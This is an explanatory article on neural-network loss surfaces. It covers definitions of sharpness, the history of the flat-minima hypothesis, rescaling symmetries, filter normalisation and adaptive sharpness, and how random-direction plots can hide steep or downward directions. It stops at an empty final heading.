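# Loss-surface geometry, test loss and regularisation: what plots of trained networks can show

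## Loss surfaces, flat minima and regularisation

The loss surface of a neural network is its loss on a fixed set of examples, as a function of all its weights. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, and the loss is a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Nobody can draw a surface over millions of dimensions, so researchers plot a slice, which is the loss along one line or one plane through weight space. In many papers, researchers show slices for two trained networks side by side and take the wider basin as a sign that its network will do better on new data, or that some change to the training has worked. Judging that inference requires some definitions, because people often use the same words for different quantities.

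### Loss, error and the generalisation gap

Training loss is the average loss over the training examples, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower it. Test loss is the average loss over examples not used in training. It estimates the expected loss over all the data the network might be given, which nobody can compute because the true distribution is unknown. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines these quantities formally. Test error, by contrast, is the share of test examples that the network gets wrong.

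The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on the training set and on the test set. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as test loss minus training loss, while other papers subtract accuracies. A small gap doesn't by itself mean that a network performs well, since a network with a loss of 2.0 on both sets has a gap of zero and may still be useless.

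A classifier's test loss can change while its test error stays the same. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Suppose there are two classes and two test examples, and the network gets the first example right and the second wrong. Multiplying its raw outputs by three doesn't change which class it picks for either example, so its test error stays at one half, but its test loss can change.

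| | Original outputs | Outputs times three |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, example 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the right answer, example 2 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Test loss (average over both) | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Test error | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying a network's outputs by any constant above 1 does not change the class it predicts, as *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) notes. But it makes the network more confident when it is wrong, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily.

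Ordinary training produces the same effect. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent drives the training loss to zero by growing the weights without limit, while their direction slowly settles. The loss on every test example on the wrong side of the final boundary then keeps growing, and the test loss rises with the logarithm of training time. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

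Language models behave similarly when they see the same text many times. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a model with one billion weights trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens, or word pieces. Its loss on held-out text eventually rose, but on multiple-choice tests the difference in loss between the right option and the wrong ones, which decides the answer, kept widening. A claim that flatness goes with "better generalisation" may therefore be true of loss and false of error, or the reverse.

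### Minima and sharpness

A minimum is a point in weight space where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Many classifiers never reach a minimum in this strict sense. In the setting that Soudry and colleagues analysed, the loss can always fall a little further if the weights grow. In practice, "minimum" usually means the point where training stopped.

At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero and the local shape depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports that trained networks consistently have a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero, which means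 the loss is nearly flat in most directions and curves sharply in a few.

Sharpness measures how fast the loss rises when the weights change. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss from any step of length up to a radius ρ. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise over random steps of length ρ. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, tie the worst case to the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, λ, and the average case to its trace, T. For a small radius at a minimum, the worst case is about ρ²λ/2 and the average case is about ρ²T/(2D), where D is the number of weights.

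Worst-case and average sharpness can rank networks differently. In a toy example, two networks have two weights each. The first has curvatures of 100 and 1, and the second has 60 and 60. If the weights move a distance of 0.1 from the minimum, the loss rises by at most 0.50 for the first network and 0.30 for the second. Averaged over all directions, it rises by 0.25 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

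Conventions also differ, so a sharpness figure means little without its measure and radius. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) add random noise of size ρ to each weight separately, which makes the whole step far longer than ρ and removes the division by D. They also point out that, away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness at a small radius depends mainly on the slope rather than the curvature.

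### What the common regularisers do

Regularisation is any change to training meant to improve results on new data. Weight decay penalises large weights, so each update also shrinks them a little. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as images flipped, rotated or shifted sideways. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread across the current batch of examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, aiming to lower the loss there as well.

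Of these five methods, only SAM is explicitly designed to reduce sharpness. The claim that weight decay or dropout helped because it led to a wide basin is an additional hypothesis about how the method works.

### Where the flatness hypothesis came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed an algorithm that searches for flat regions of weight space in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), and developed it at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They define a flat minimum as a large connected region in which the error stays roughly constant. Weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than weights at a sharp one, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. According to the minimum description length principle, networks with shorter descriptions should generalise better.

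Their algorithm defines a box around the current weights. Its half-width along each weight is the distance that weight can move before the network's outputs change noticeably. The wider the box, the fewer bits are needed to specify the weights, so the algorithm minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows as the box shrinks. This condition is stricter than a flat loss surface because it requires the outputs, and not only the loss, to stay nearly the same.

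Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiments were small. In one, they trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points, a task on which even the best possible classifier errs 9.27% of the time. Ordinary training exceeded that error rate by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and their method, flat minimum search, by at most 0.25. In another, the networks had to predict the direction of the German stock index from 24 training cases, and flat minimum search beat ordinary training, weight decay and a pruning method. The paper also contains an early example of loss and classification error diverging. Flat minimum search typically classified more cases correctly than weight decay, but its squared error was often higher because its few mistakes came with large outputs.

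Nearly twenty years later Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used the idea to explain a practical problem. Networks learn in small steps, each based on a batch of training examples. Larger batches spread more easily over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they gave worse results on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of 10% of the training set, and repeated everything five times. Training accuracy came out high in both regimes. Test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six networks, by 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 5.3 on the hardest image task. (They call this shortfall the "generalization gap", a different sense from the one above.)

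They measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest loss and expressing the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. With the larger of their two boxes, the small-batch solutions scored between 1 and 30 and the large-batch solutions between 205 and 925. The loss along the line joining the two solutions showed the same contrast. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space.

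Keskar and colleagues argued that the noise in small-batch gradient estimates pushes the weights out of narrow basins until they settle in a wide one. They also started large-batch training from weights that small-batch training had reached. After enough small-batch epochs, the large-batch run ended in a flatter region with better test accuracy, which fits this explanation.

These results establish a strong association, but larger batches affect more than sharpness, because they also reduce the number of updates a network makes in each pass through the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer and colleagues, 2017), published within a year, traced the shortfall to the small number of updates and found that adjusting that number could remove it entirely. The survey also reports that Goyal and colleagues trained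 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with batches of up to 8,192 and lost no accuracy. These findings did not refute the flatness hypothesis, but they weakened the argument for it from large batches.

### From a plot to a regulariser

Suppose a paper shows two slices, one from a network trained with a regulariser and one from a network trained without it, and the basin is wider with the regulariser. Concluding that the regulariser works by finding flat minima requires three conditions, any of which can fail independently. The plot must reflect the real geometry around the trained weights. That geometry must track test loss. The regulariser must also affect test loss through the geometry, rather than through some other mechanism that also reshapes the surface.

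*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) shows how a plot of the loss can mislead. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. With weight decay, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide, although small batches gave better test results both times. The plots changed because weight decay changed the size of the weights. Batch normalisation makes the overall scale of the weights irrelevant to this network's outputs, but a step of fixed length disturbs small weights more than large ones. When the steps were scaled to the weights, the large-batch solutions again looked slightly sharper, consistent with their higher test error. The geometry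 may therefore have tracked test performance in both cases, even though the first plots misrepresented it.

Even a perfect measurement of the geometry may be a poor guide to test loss. Suppose the two-example classifier is linear and assigns a probability of 0.73 to the right answer for every training example. The curvature of the training loss is then proportional to 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Tripling the weights raises the probability to 0.95 and cuts that factor to about 0.045. This change makes the surface more than four times flatter, but it also nearly doubles the test loss. Measuring sharpness relative to the size of the weights does not solve this problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this measure also approaches zero if the weights of such a classifier keep growing.

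In real networks, loss-surface geometry seems loosely related to test results. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that flat minima on a given surface do better than most sharp ones. It also reports that some sharp minima do better than the flattest, but that gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

Weight decay can limit the size of a classifier's outputs, which may lower the test loss without changing any predictions and will also change the curvature. A plot cannot separate these two effects. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues note that penalising the size of the weights often improves test performance, but that this size is an unreliable guide to which networks generalise, because rescaling the layers can change it without changing the network's function.

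Keskar and colleagues had already encountered the problem in 2016, when they added data augmentation to large-batch training on their four image networks. Test accuracy came within about 1.5 percentage points of the small-batch accuracy on two networks and exceeded it on the other two. Sharpness fell by between a third and two thirds, but it stayed several times higher than they had measured for small batches without augmentation. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come through flatter minima, but on the two networks where large batches were now more accurate, sharpness was still more than twenty times the small-batch value without augmentation.

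*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that image classifiers trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM often ended in sharper minima than unregularised ones and still generalised better. In those cases, flatness, at least as the paper measures it, cannot explain the improvement.

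## How a picture of the loss surface is drawn

To plot a loss surface, researchers take a set of weights, change them in small steps along one or two directions, measure the loss after each step, and draw the results as a curve, a contour map or a surface. How wide the basin looks depends on where the plot is centred, which directions it follows and how long each step is, and these choices differ between papers.

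### Lines and planes through weight space

The simplest plot joins two trained networks that have the same architecture. If their weights are θ and θ′, the plot shows

f(α) = L((1 − α)θ + αθ′)

The network has the weights θ at α = 0 and θ′ at α = 1, and for values of α in between, each weight is a blend of the two. Keskar and colleagues plotted their comparison of small and large batches along such a line.

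A plane needs a centre θ* and two directions, δ and η, each a list of numbers as long as the list of weights:

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

The centre is usually the trained network, but it can be any point. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) covers small networks that learn to solve differential equations, and plots their loss over nine pairs of random directions. The loss looked like a smooth bowl around the trained weights, but the plots around the random starting weights contained saddle points, where the loss rises in one direction and falls in another. A bowl-shaped plot therefore describes the surface near the trained weights, and the surface that training crossed earlier may look quite different.

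Many researchers draw δ and η at random, taking each entry from a normal distribution. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. Li and colleagues give the typical cosine of the angle between them as about √(2/(πn)) for n weights, which is 0.0008 for a million weights. Random planes show the training path poorly because it is nearly perpendicular to them too. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the saved weights vary most. In their runs, just two of these directions accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation along the path.

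There are other ways to choose the plane. *Quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons exhibit less fragmented loss landscapes* (2026) uses as its axes the line from the starting weights to the final weights and the perpendicular direction in which the training path varies most. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe a plane through three separately trained solutions, with one at the centre and the two directions pointing from it to the others.

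The choice of directions can determine whether a plot shows a basin. Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019), in *GradVis*, plotted a single training run of a small image classifier on three planes. On a random plane, the surface was noisy and relatively flat, and the training path barely moved. On the PCA plane, the path spiralled into a minimum. They distrust that spiral because PCA produces much the same curve from a random walk in many dimensions. They preferred the plane of the two Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where the path ran along the gradient and into a valley. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a network that helps to control a spacecraft's orientation. On a random plane, its loss formed a shallow arch with no well-defined basin, although the paper interprets the controller's behaviour the same way on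 the random and PCA planes.

A plot of the loss along a random direction reflects average sharpness, while a plot along the Hessian's top eigenvector reflects worst-case sharpness, so the two plots cannot be compared. Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has a trace of 1,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 100. The curvature along a random direction of length 1 is on average the trace divided by the number of weights, or 0.001. The curvature along the top eigenvector is 100.

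Directions built from gradients lie between these extremes. For a language model with eight billion weights, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes both directions by scaling gradients of the loss by random factors. The paper treats the two directions as nearly perpendicular because the space has so many dimensions. This assumption is safe for independent random directions, but directions that share a gradient are nearly perpendicular only if the random factors average out to about zero.

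### Range, data and batch normalisation

The next step is to choose the range of α and β and the number of grid points. A grid of 51 by 51 points needs 2,601 losses, each of which takes a full pass over the data. For ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers, this took Li and colleagues about an hour on a workstation with four graphics processors. Their finest grids had 251 by 251 points, or 63,001 losses, which would take about a day at the same speed. Chatzimichailidis and colleagues timed a smaller network on only two batches of 256 examples. A grid of 50 by 50 points took 320 seconds, and one of 100 by 100 took 1,890 seconds.

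The plotted range matters because almost any smooth minimum looks like a parabola from close enough, while a very wide range squeezes the area around the solution into a few grid points. A logarithmic loss axis, which Li and colleagues used for one well-known pair of surfaces, makes small and large losses easier to see together but changes how steep the walls look.

To save time, some researchers compute the loss on a single batch instead of the whole training set. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) does this and keeps the batch fixed, so that only the weights change from one grid point to the next. The plot shows the loss surface for that batch, and another batch would give a somewhat different surface.

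If a regularised network trained on augmented images and an unregularised one on the originals, plotting each on its own training loss compares two different surfaces. When measuring sharpness, Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same unaugmented training examples for every network. Weight decay causes a similar problem if the plotted loss includes its penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction of length 1.

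During training, each batch-normalisation layer keeps running estimates of the mean and variance of its inputs, which it uses once training is over. On a line between two solutions, these estimates must change along with the weights, or the curve will not show the true losses at its two ends. For planes with random directions, Li and colleagues perturb all parameters except those of batch normalisation.

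### Why the scale of the weights matters

The length of a step is the hardest choice, because many networks can change the size of their weights without changing what they compute. Such a change is known as a rescaling symmetry. The smallest example is a network with one input and two weights, a and b, that multiply the input in turn. If the input is 1 and the right answer is 1, the squared error is

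L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

Every pair of weights with ab = 1 has zero loss, and all these pairs compute the same function. But their curvatures differ. The second derivative of the loss is 2b² with respect to a and 2a² with respect to b, so the trace of the Hessian is 2a² + 2b².

| | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Product ab | 1 | 1 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 200.02 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to b | 0.01 | 1.00 |
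| Loss after increasing b by 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trace with each term multiplied by its squared weight | 4 | 4 |

The solution at (10, 0.1) is fifty times sharper than the one at (1, 1) when sharpness is measured by the trace, although the two networks would give the same results on any test set. The difference disappears when each weight moves in proportion to its size. The weighted trace is then a² × 2b² + b² × 2a² = 4(ab)², which is 4 wherever ab = 1.

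Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, gave the general construction. It applies to networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So if θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two successive layers, the change

(θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α)

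leaves the network's output the same for every input. Second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², those within the second layer grow by α², and the mixed ones stay as they were. By choosing α, one can therefore make the largest Hessian eigenvalue of any minimum as large as one likes, as long as the Hessian there is not zero.

Looking at more eigenvalues does not solve the problem. In a deeper network, one can scale down the weights in every layer except the smallest, and scale up the weights in that layer to keep the network's output the same. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, this rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen bound.

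Dinh and colleagues also tested two older definitions of flatness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition uses the volume of the region around a minimum where the error is nearly constant. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite around every minimum where neither layer is all zeros, because the layers can be rescaled without limit while the loss stays the same. Volume therefore can't rank one minimum above another. Keskar and colleagues' measure, the highest loss within a small region around the solution, also fails under rescaling. The first layer can be shrunk until its length equals the radius of the search, so that the search region includes a network whose first layer is all zeros and which gives the same answer to every input. The measured sharpness is then at least as large as the difference in loss between the trained network and the best constant guess.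 Dinh and colleagues could not prove the same for Keskar and colleagues' other version, which searches only a random subspace.

Their last argument goes beyond rescaling. The weights are only one way to label the functions a network can compute, and a different labelling can make one minimum flatter and another sharper without changing any function. Weight normalisation, for instance, writes a weight vector as a length times a direction, and stores the direction as a vector whose own length has no effect. With that labelling, every minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp or flat.

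This rules out raw sharpness as a quantity that determines test loss by itself. It doesn't show that training ends at such lopsided points, since Dinh and colleagues built them by hand. They acknowledge that, among the minima found by standard training, those that generalise well have tended to be flatter. Comparing two plots can mislead if the training methods leave the weights at different scales. This is especially a problem when comparing training with and without weight decay, because weight decay shrinks the weights.

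### Filter normalisation

Li and colleagues deal with the problem by scaling the plotting direction to match the weights, one filter at a time. A filter here is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or that feeds one neuron in a fully connected layer. They draw a random direction d and then replace the part that belongs to filter j of layer i:

dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) × ‖θᵢⱼ‖

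The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. After this step, each part of the direction has the same norm as the filter it perturbs, so α = 0.1 moves every filter in the network by 10% of its norm.

Papers that cite this procedure do not always follow it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes its method as the same as Li and colleagues', but scales each direction as a whole to a length of 1 and plots from −1 to 1. The edge of that plot is a move of 2% for a network whose weight vector has length 50, and 1% for one whose weight vector has length 100. The network with larger weights will tend to look flatter for that reason alone, which is the distortion that filter normalisation is meant to remove.

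It is possible to work out what curvature a filter-normalised plot shows on average. Number the filters 1, 2, 3 and so on through the whole network, and let filter i have nᵢ weights. Write Hᵢⱼ for the block of the Hessian that holds the second derivatives between filters i and j. The direction's part for filter i is ‖θᵢ‖uᵢ, where uᵢ is a random vector of length 1. The curvature along the whole direction is then

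dᵀHd = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖θᵢ‖ ‖θⱼ‖ uᵢᵀHᵢⱼuⱼ

When i and j are different filters, uᵢ and uⱼ are independent and each averages to zero, so the term vanishes on average. When they are the same filter, uᵢ is equally likely to point in any direction, and the average of uᵢᵀHᵢᵢuᵢ is the trace of Hᵢᵢ divided by nᵢ. The expected curvature is therefore

E[dᵀHd] = Σᵢ (‖θᵢ‖² / nᵢ) × trace(Hᵢᵢ)

It is the sum, over filters, of each filter's mean squared weight times the trace of its block of the Hessian. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 multiplies the mean squared weight by 100 and divides the trace by 100, so their product stays the same.

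In the two-weight example, each weight is its own filter, and the formula gives an average curvature of 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The curvature along a single direction can still differ greatly from this average. Up to a sign, there are only two filter-normalised directions, and the curvature is 8 along (a, b) and 0 along (a, −b). Large networks average over many more terms, which probably explains why Li and colleagues got ten curves of nearly the same shape from ten random directions for a nine-layer network. For a 56-layer network with a much rougher surface, repeated plots differed visibly, though all of them looked rough.

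The usual normalisation gives a filter with a norm of zero a step of length zero, so the plot leaves out layers whose weights are all zero. *Intriguing Properties of Dynamic Sampling Networks* (2025) studies image networks in which some convolution weights start at zero, so it builds its directions from gradient updates instead. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* uses the normalisation throughout, but reports that experiments without it led to mostly the same conclusions.

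### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, turned the same idea into a number. Where ordinary worst-case sharpness searches a ball of radius ρ, adaptive sharpness stretches the ball to fit the weights:

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all steps ε with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here T is a diagonal matrix with a scale for each weight. In the element-wise version the scale is the weight's absolute value, and in the filter-wise version it is the norm of the weight's filter. Kwon and colleagues illustrate the effect by moving from (1, 1) to (3, 1/3), which keeps the product of the two weights at 1. An ordinary ball stays round and reaches a higher loss at the new point. The adaptive region becomes an ellipse, three times as wide and a third as tall, and reaches the same loss as before.

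They note that the filter-wise version uses the same scaling as Li and colleagues' plots, which Li and colleagues had justified by experiment, without a theoretical argument. Their own proof of invariance requires the scales in T to change in step with the weights. Element-wise scaling always meets this requirement. They exclude scaling by the norm of a whole layer because it fails to meet it. They accept filter-wise scaling, although it meets the requirement only when a rescaling multiplies all the weights in a filter by the same factor.

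Filter normalisation removes differences in scale between whole layers, but not every difference between neurons in the same layer. Suppose two hidden neurons feed one output, their outgoing weights are both 1, and the curvature along each outgoing weight is 2. The two outgoing weights form one filter, which contributes (2/2) × 4 = 4 to the expected curvature. If we multiply the incoming weight of one hidden neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but its outgoing weights become 0.1 and 1 and their curvatures become 200 and 2. The filter's contribution rises to (1.01/2) × 202, or about 102. With element-wise scaling, it stays at 0.01 × 200 + 1 × 2 = 4.

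Andriushchenko and colleagues work with the element-wise version. For the average case, they add random noise to each weight with a standard deviation of ρ times the weight's size. When ρ is small, the expected rise in loss is about

(ρ²/2) × Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ

where Hᵢᵢ is now the curvature along the single weight wᵢ. The sum is the weighted trace from the two-weight example, and it is also what the formula for filter-normalised plots becomes when every filter has one weight. For the worst case at a minimum, the sum gives way to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after each entry is multiplied by the sizes of its two weights. In the two-weight example that eigenvalue is 4 at both points as well.

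They also show that this invariance covers modern architectures such as transformers. Attention layers multiply a query matrix by a key matrix, so scaling one up and the other down can leave the output unchanged. Element-wise adaptive sharpness does not change under this rescaling, or under the rescaling of layers around a ReLU.

Keskar and colleagues had already made their search box larger for larger weights. Kwon and colleagues treat the resulting sharpness measure as a special case of adaptive sharpness, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues say that it reduces the dependence on scale without removing it. Andriushchenko and colleagues seem to be right, because the sides of the box grow with the size of the weight plus a constant, and the constant stays the same when the weights are rescaled.

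None of these measures corrects for a classifier that grows more confident, because that changes the outputs and so is not a symmetry. The usual remedy is logit normalisation, which divides the raw outputs for each example by their standard deviation across the classes before measuring sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit it to Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, whose *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) also proposed a definition of flatness that is free of the known problems with scale. Removing these distortions makes comparisons fairer, but the corrected measure doesn't necessarily predict test performance, and in Andriushchenko and colleagues' later tests on larger models it mostly did not.

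### Li and colleagues' experiments

The argument for using filter normalisation to judge test performance relies on Li and colleagues' own plots. The best known come from VGG-9, the plain nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where weight decay reversed which solution looked sharp.

Li and colleagues trace the reversal to the number of updates, which affected the size of the weights. The network with the larger weights looked flatter both with and without weight decay. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes about 390 updates with small batches and about six with large ones. Without weight decay, the weights grew steadily during training, and the small-batch network ended up with the larger weights. With weight decay, every update also shrinks the weights, and the small-batch network ended up with the smaller ones.

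They repeated the comparison with ResNet-56, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output, and with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The test errors for all sixteen runs are below, where SGD means ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

| Network and optimiser | Batch size | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-9, SGD | 128 | 7.37% | 6.00% |
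| VGG-9, SGD | 8,192 | 11.07% | 10.19% |
| VGG-9, Adam | 128 | 7.44% | 7.80% |
| VGG-9, Adam | 8,192 | 10.91% | 9.52% |
| ResNet-56, SGD | 128 | 8.26% | 5.89% |
| ResNet-56, SGD | 4,096 | 13.93% | 10.59% |
| ResNet-56, Adam | 128 | 9.55% | 7.67% |
| ResNet-56, Adam | 4,096 | 14.30% | 12.36% |

Weight decay lowered the test error in seven of the eight pairs. On ResNet-56 it lowered the error by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The tables give one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

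Filter normalisation removed most of the contrast between the VGG-9 solutions and left the large-batch ones looking slightly sharper. In one version of the paper, Li and colleagues also claim that Adam's solutions looked sharper and did worse on test data than SGD's. The VGG-9 errors agree with this for batches of 128, but for batches of 8,192 Adam had a lower test error than SGD, with or without weight decay.

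Li and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of networks with and without skip connections. With skip connections, the surface around the solution was smooth at 20, 56 and 110 layers, and the innermost contours had almost the same width at 20 layers as at 110. Without them, the 20-layer network still had a smooth basin, but the surface was steep and jagged at 56 and 110 layers. Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections.

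The networks with jagged surfaces had high test error, which the paper takes as evidence that the geometry affects generalisation. But these networks also had high training error, which suggests that much of their test error came from fitting the training data poorly.

| Layers | Skip connections | Training error | Test error | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 0.29% | 7.37% | 7.1 |
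| 56 | Yes | 0.05% | 5.89% | 5.8 |
| 110 | Yes | 0.04% | 5.79% | 5.7 |
| 20 | No | 0.56% | 8.18% | 7.6 |
| 56 | No | 6.49% | 13.31% | 6.8 |
| 110 | No | 8.73% | 16.44% | 7.7 |

Test error varies by more than 10 percentage points across these six networks, but the generalisation gap varies by only about 2. The deep networks without skip connections did badly on new images largely because they had not learned the training images. Their plots may reflect how hard a network is to train more than how well it generalises. However, in one further run with a smaller initial learning rate, the 56-layer network without skip connections reached a training error of 0.70%, yet its test error was still 10.83%. Removing the skip connections seems to have widened the gap in that case.

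Li and colleagues also widened the 56-layer networks, using two, four and eight times as many filters per layer. The basins looked wider, and the test error fell from 5.89% to 3.93% with skip connections and from 13.31% to 8.70% without. They concluded that sharpness "correlates extremely well with test error", and on their project page they call the method a reliable way of visualising sharpness.

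In the main text of the published paper, that claim rests on sixteen distinct networks with both a plot and a test error. Four are VGG-9 networks, six come from the comparison of depths, and six from the comparison of widths. Li and colleagues judged the sharpness of each by eye, and report neither a sharpness score nor a correlation coefficient. The twelve networks in the depth and width comparisons also differ from one another in architecture, so they lie on different loss surfaces. Andriushchenko and colleagues rule out such comparisons in their own study for that reason. From the four VGG-9 networks, Li and colleagues conclude that large batches gave slightly sharper solutions than small ones. They do not claim that weight decay made the filter-normalised basins wider, even though it lowered the test error at both batch sizes.

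## What a two-dimensional picture leaves out

Filter normalisation puts two plots on a comparable scale, but each plot covers only two directions out of perhaps a million. Doknic and Möller (2022), who built the *FuNNscope* tool for exploring very small networks, compare such a plot to an MRI image of one plane through the brain. They object to calling it a projection because it shows the exact loss on that plane and nothing from outside it. But when the two directions are random, the plot reflects average curvature, which can hide both steep directions and downward ones.

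### Curvature along a random direction

Suppose a network has D weights and its Hessian H has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D. Take a random direction u of length 1, and let cᵢ be its component along the i-th eigenvector. The curvature along u is

uᵀHu = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_Dc_D²

The squared components add up to 1 because u has length 1. Since u is equally likely to point in any direction, they all have the same average, which must be 1/D. The expected curvature is therefore the mean eigenvalue:

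E[uᵀHu] = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D) / D

The variance around this mean is 2/(D + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues. The two networks below have a million weights each.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | Ten of 100, the rest 0 | All 0.002 |
| Average curvature along a random direction | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Largest curvature | 100 | 0.002 |
| Largest rise in loss from a step of length 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

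In a typical random plot, B looks twice as sharp as A, although A's largest curvature is 50,000 times B's. A's curvature varies between random directions, with a standard deviation of about 0.00045, but A looks sharper than B in only about 3% of them. Filter normalisation changes how much each part of the network counts towards the average, but the plot still shows an average.

Plots of the same network along different random directions often look alike. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) attributes this to the small number of directions that still matter late in training. But averaging over many directions also makes plots look alike, so their similarity does not show that any of them came near a steep direction. The same paper finds that Hessian eigenvectors are much more informative as axes.

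*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* shows smooth bowls in which no direction looks much steeper than another. But the Hessian had a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, and the largest had grown throughout training. Plotting along random directions would produce such even bowls, because the curvature along each direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues and has the same expected value.

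### Saddles that look like minima

Averaging also hides directions in which the loss falls. Suppose that 600,000 of a million eigenvalues are +1 and 400,000 are −1. The point is a saddle, and the loss falls along 400,000 perpendicular directions. But the curvature along a random direction has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of only about 0.0014, so almost every random slice curves upwards and looks like a minimum. Even with 505,000 positive eigenvalues and 495,000 negative ones, the mean would be 0.01, about seven standard deviations above zero. With equal numbers of each, the surface would look almost flat.

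Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, calculated the expected curvature of the loss in a random plane. They draw each entry of a direction from a standard normal distribution and do not rescale the direction to length 1, so the expected curvature along it is the trace of the Hessian instead of the mean eigenvalue. On average, a saddle looks like a minimum if the trace is positive, a maximum if it is negative and a flat region if it is close to zero.

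They tested this on artificial saddles. They estimated that about 25% of random planes would fail to show a saddle when the upward and downward curvatures balanced. That estimate treats the two curvatures within a plane as independent, and allowing for their dependence raises it to about 29%. With 1,000 upward directions and, by their formula, 800 downward ones, only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed a saddle.

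Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using flatness in a random plot as a measure of generalisation, because large curvatures of opposite sign may have cancelled out. Random slices are still useful for estimating the trace of the Hessian. In their tests, fitting a parabola to the loss along many random lines and averaging the results worked about as well as the standard method, and it needs no second derivatives.

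### Hessian eigenvectors as axes

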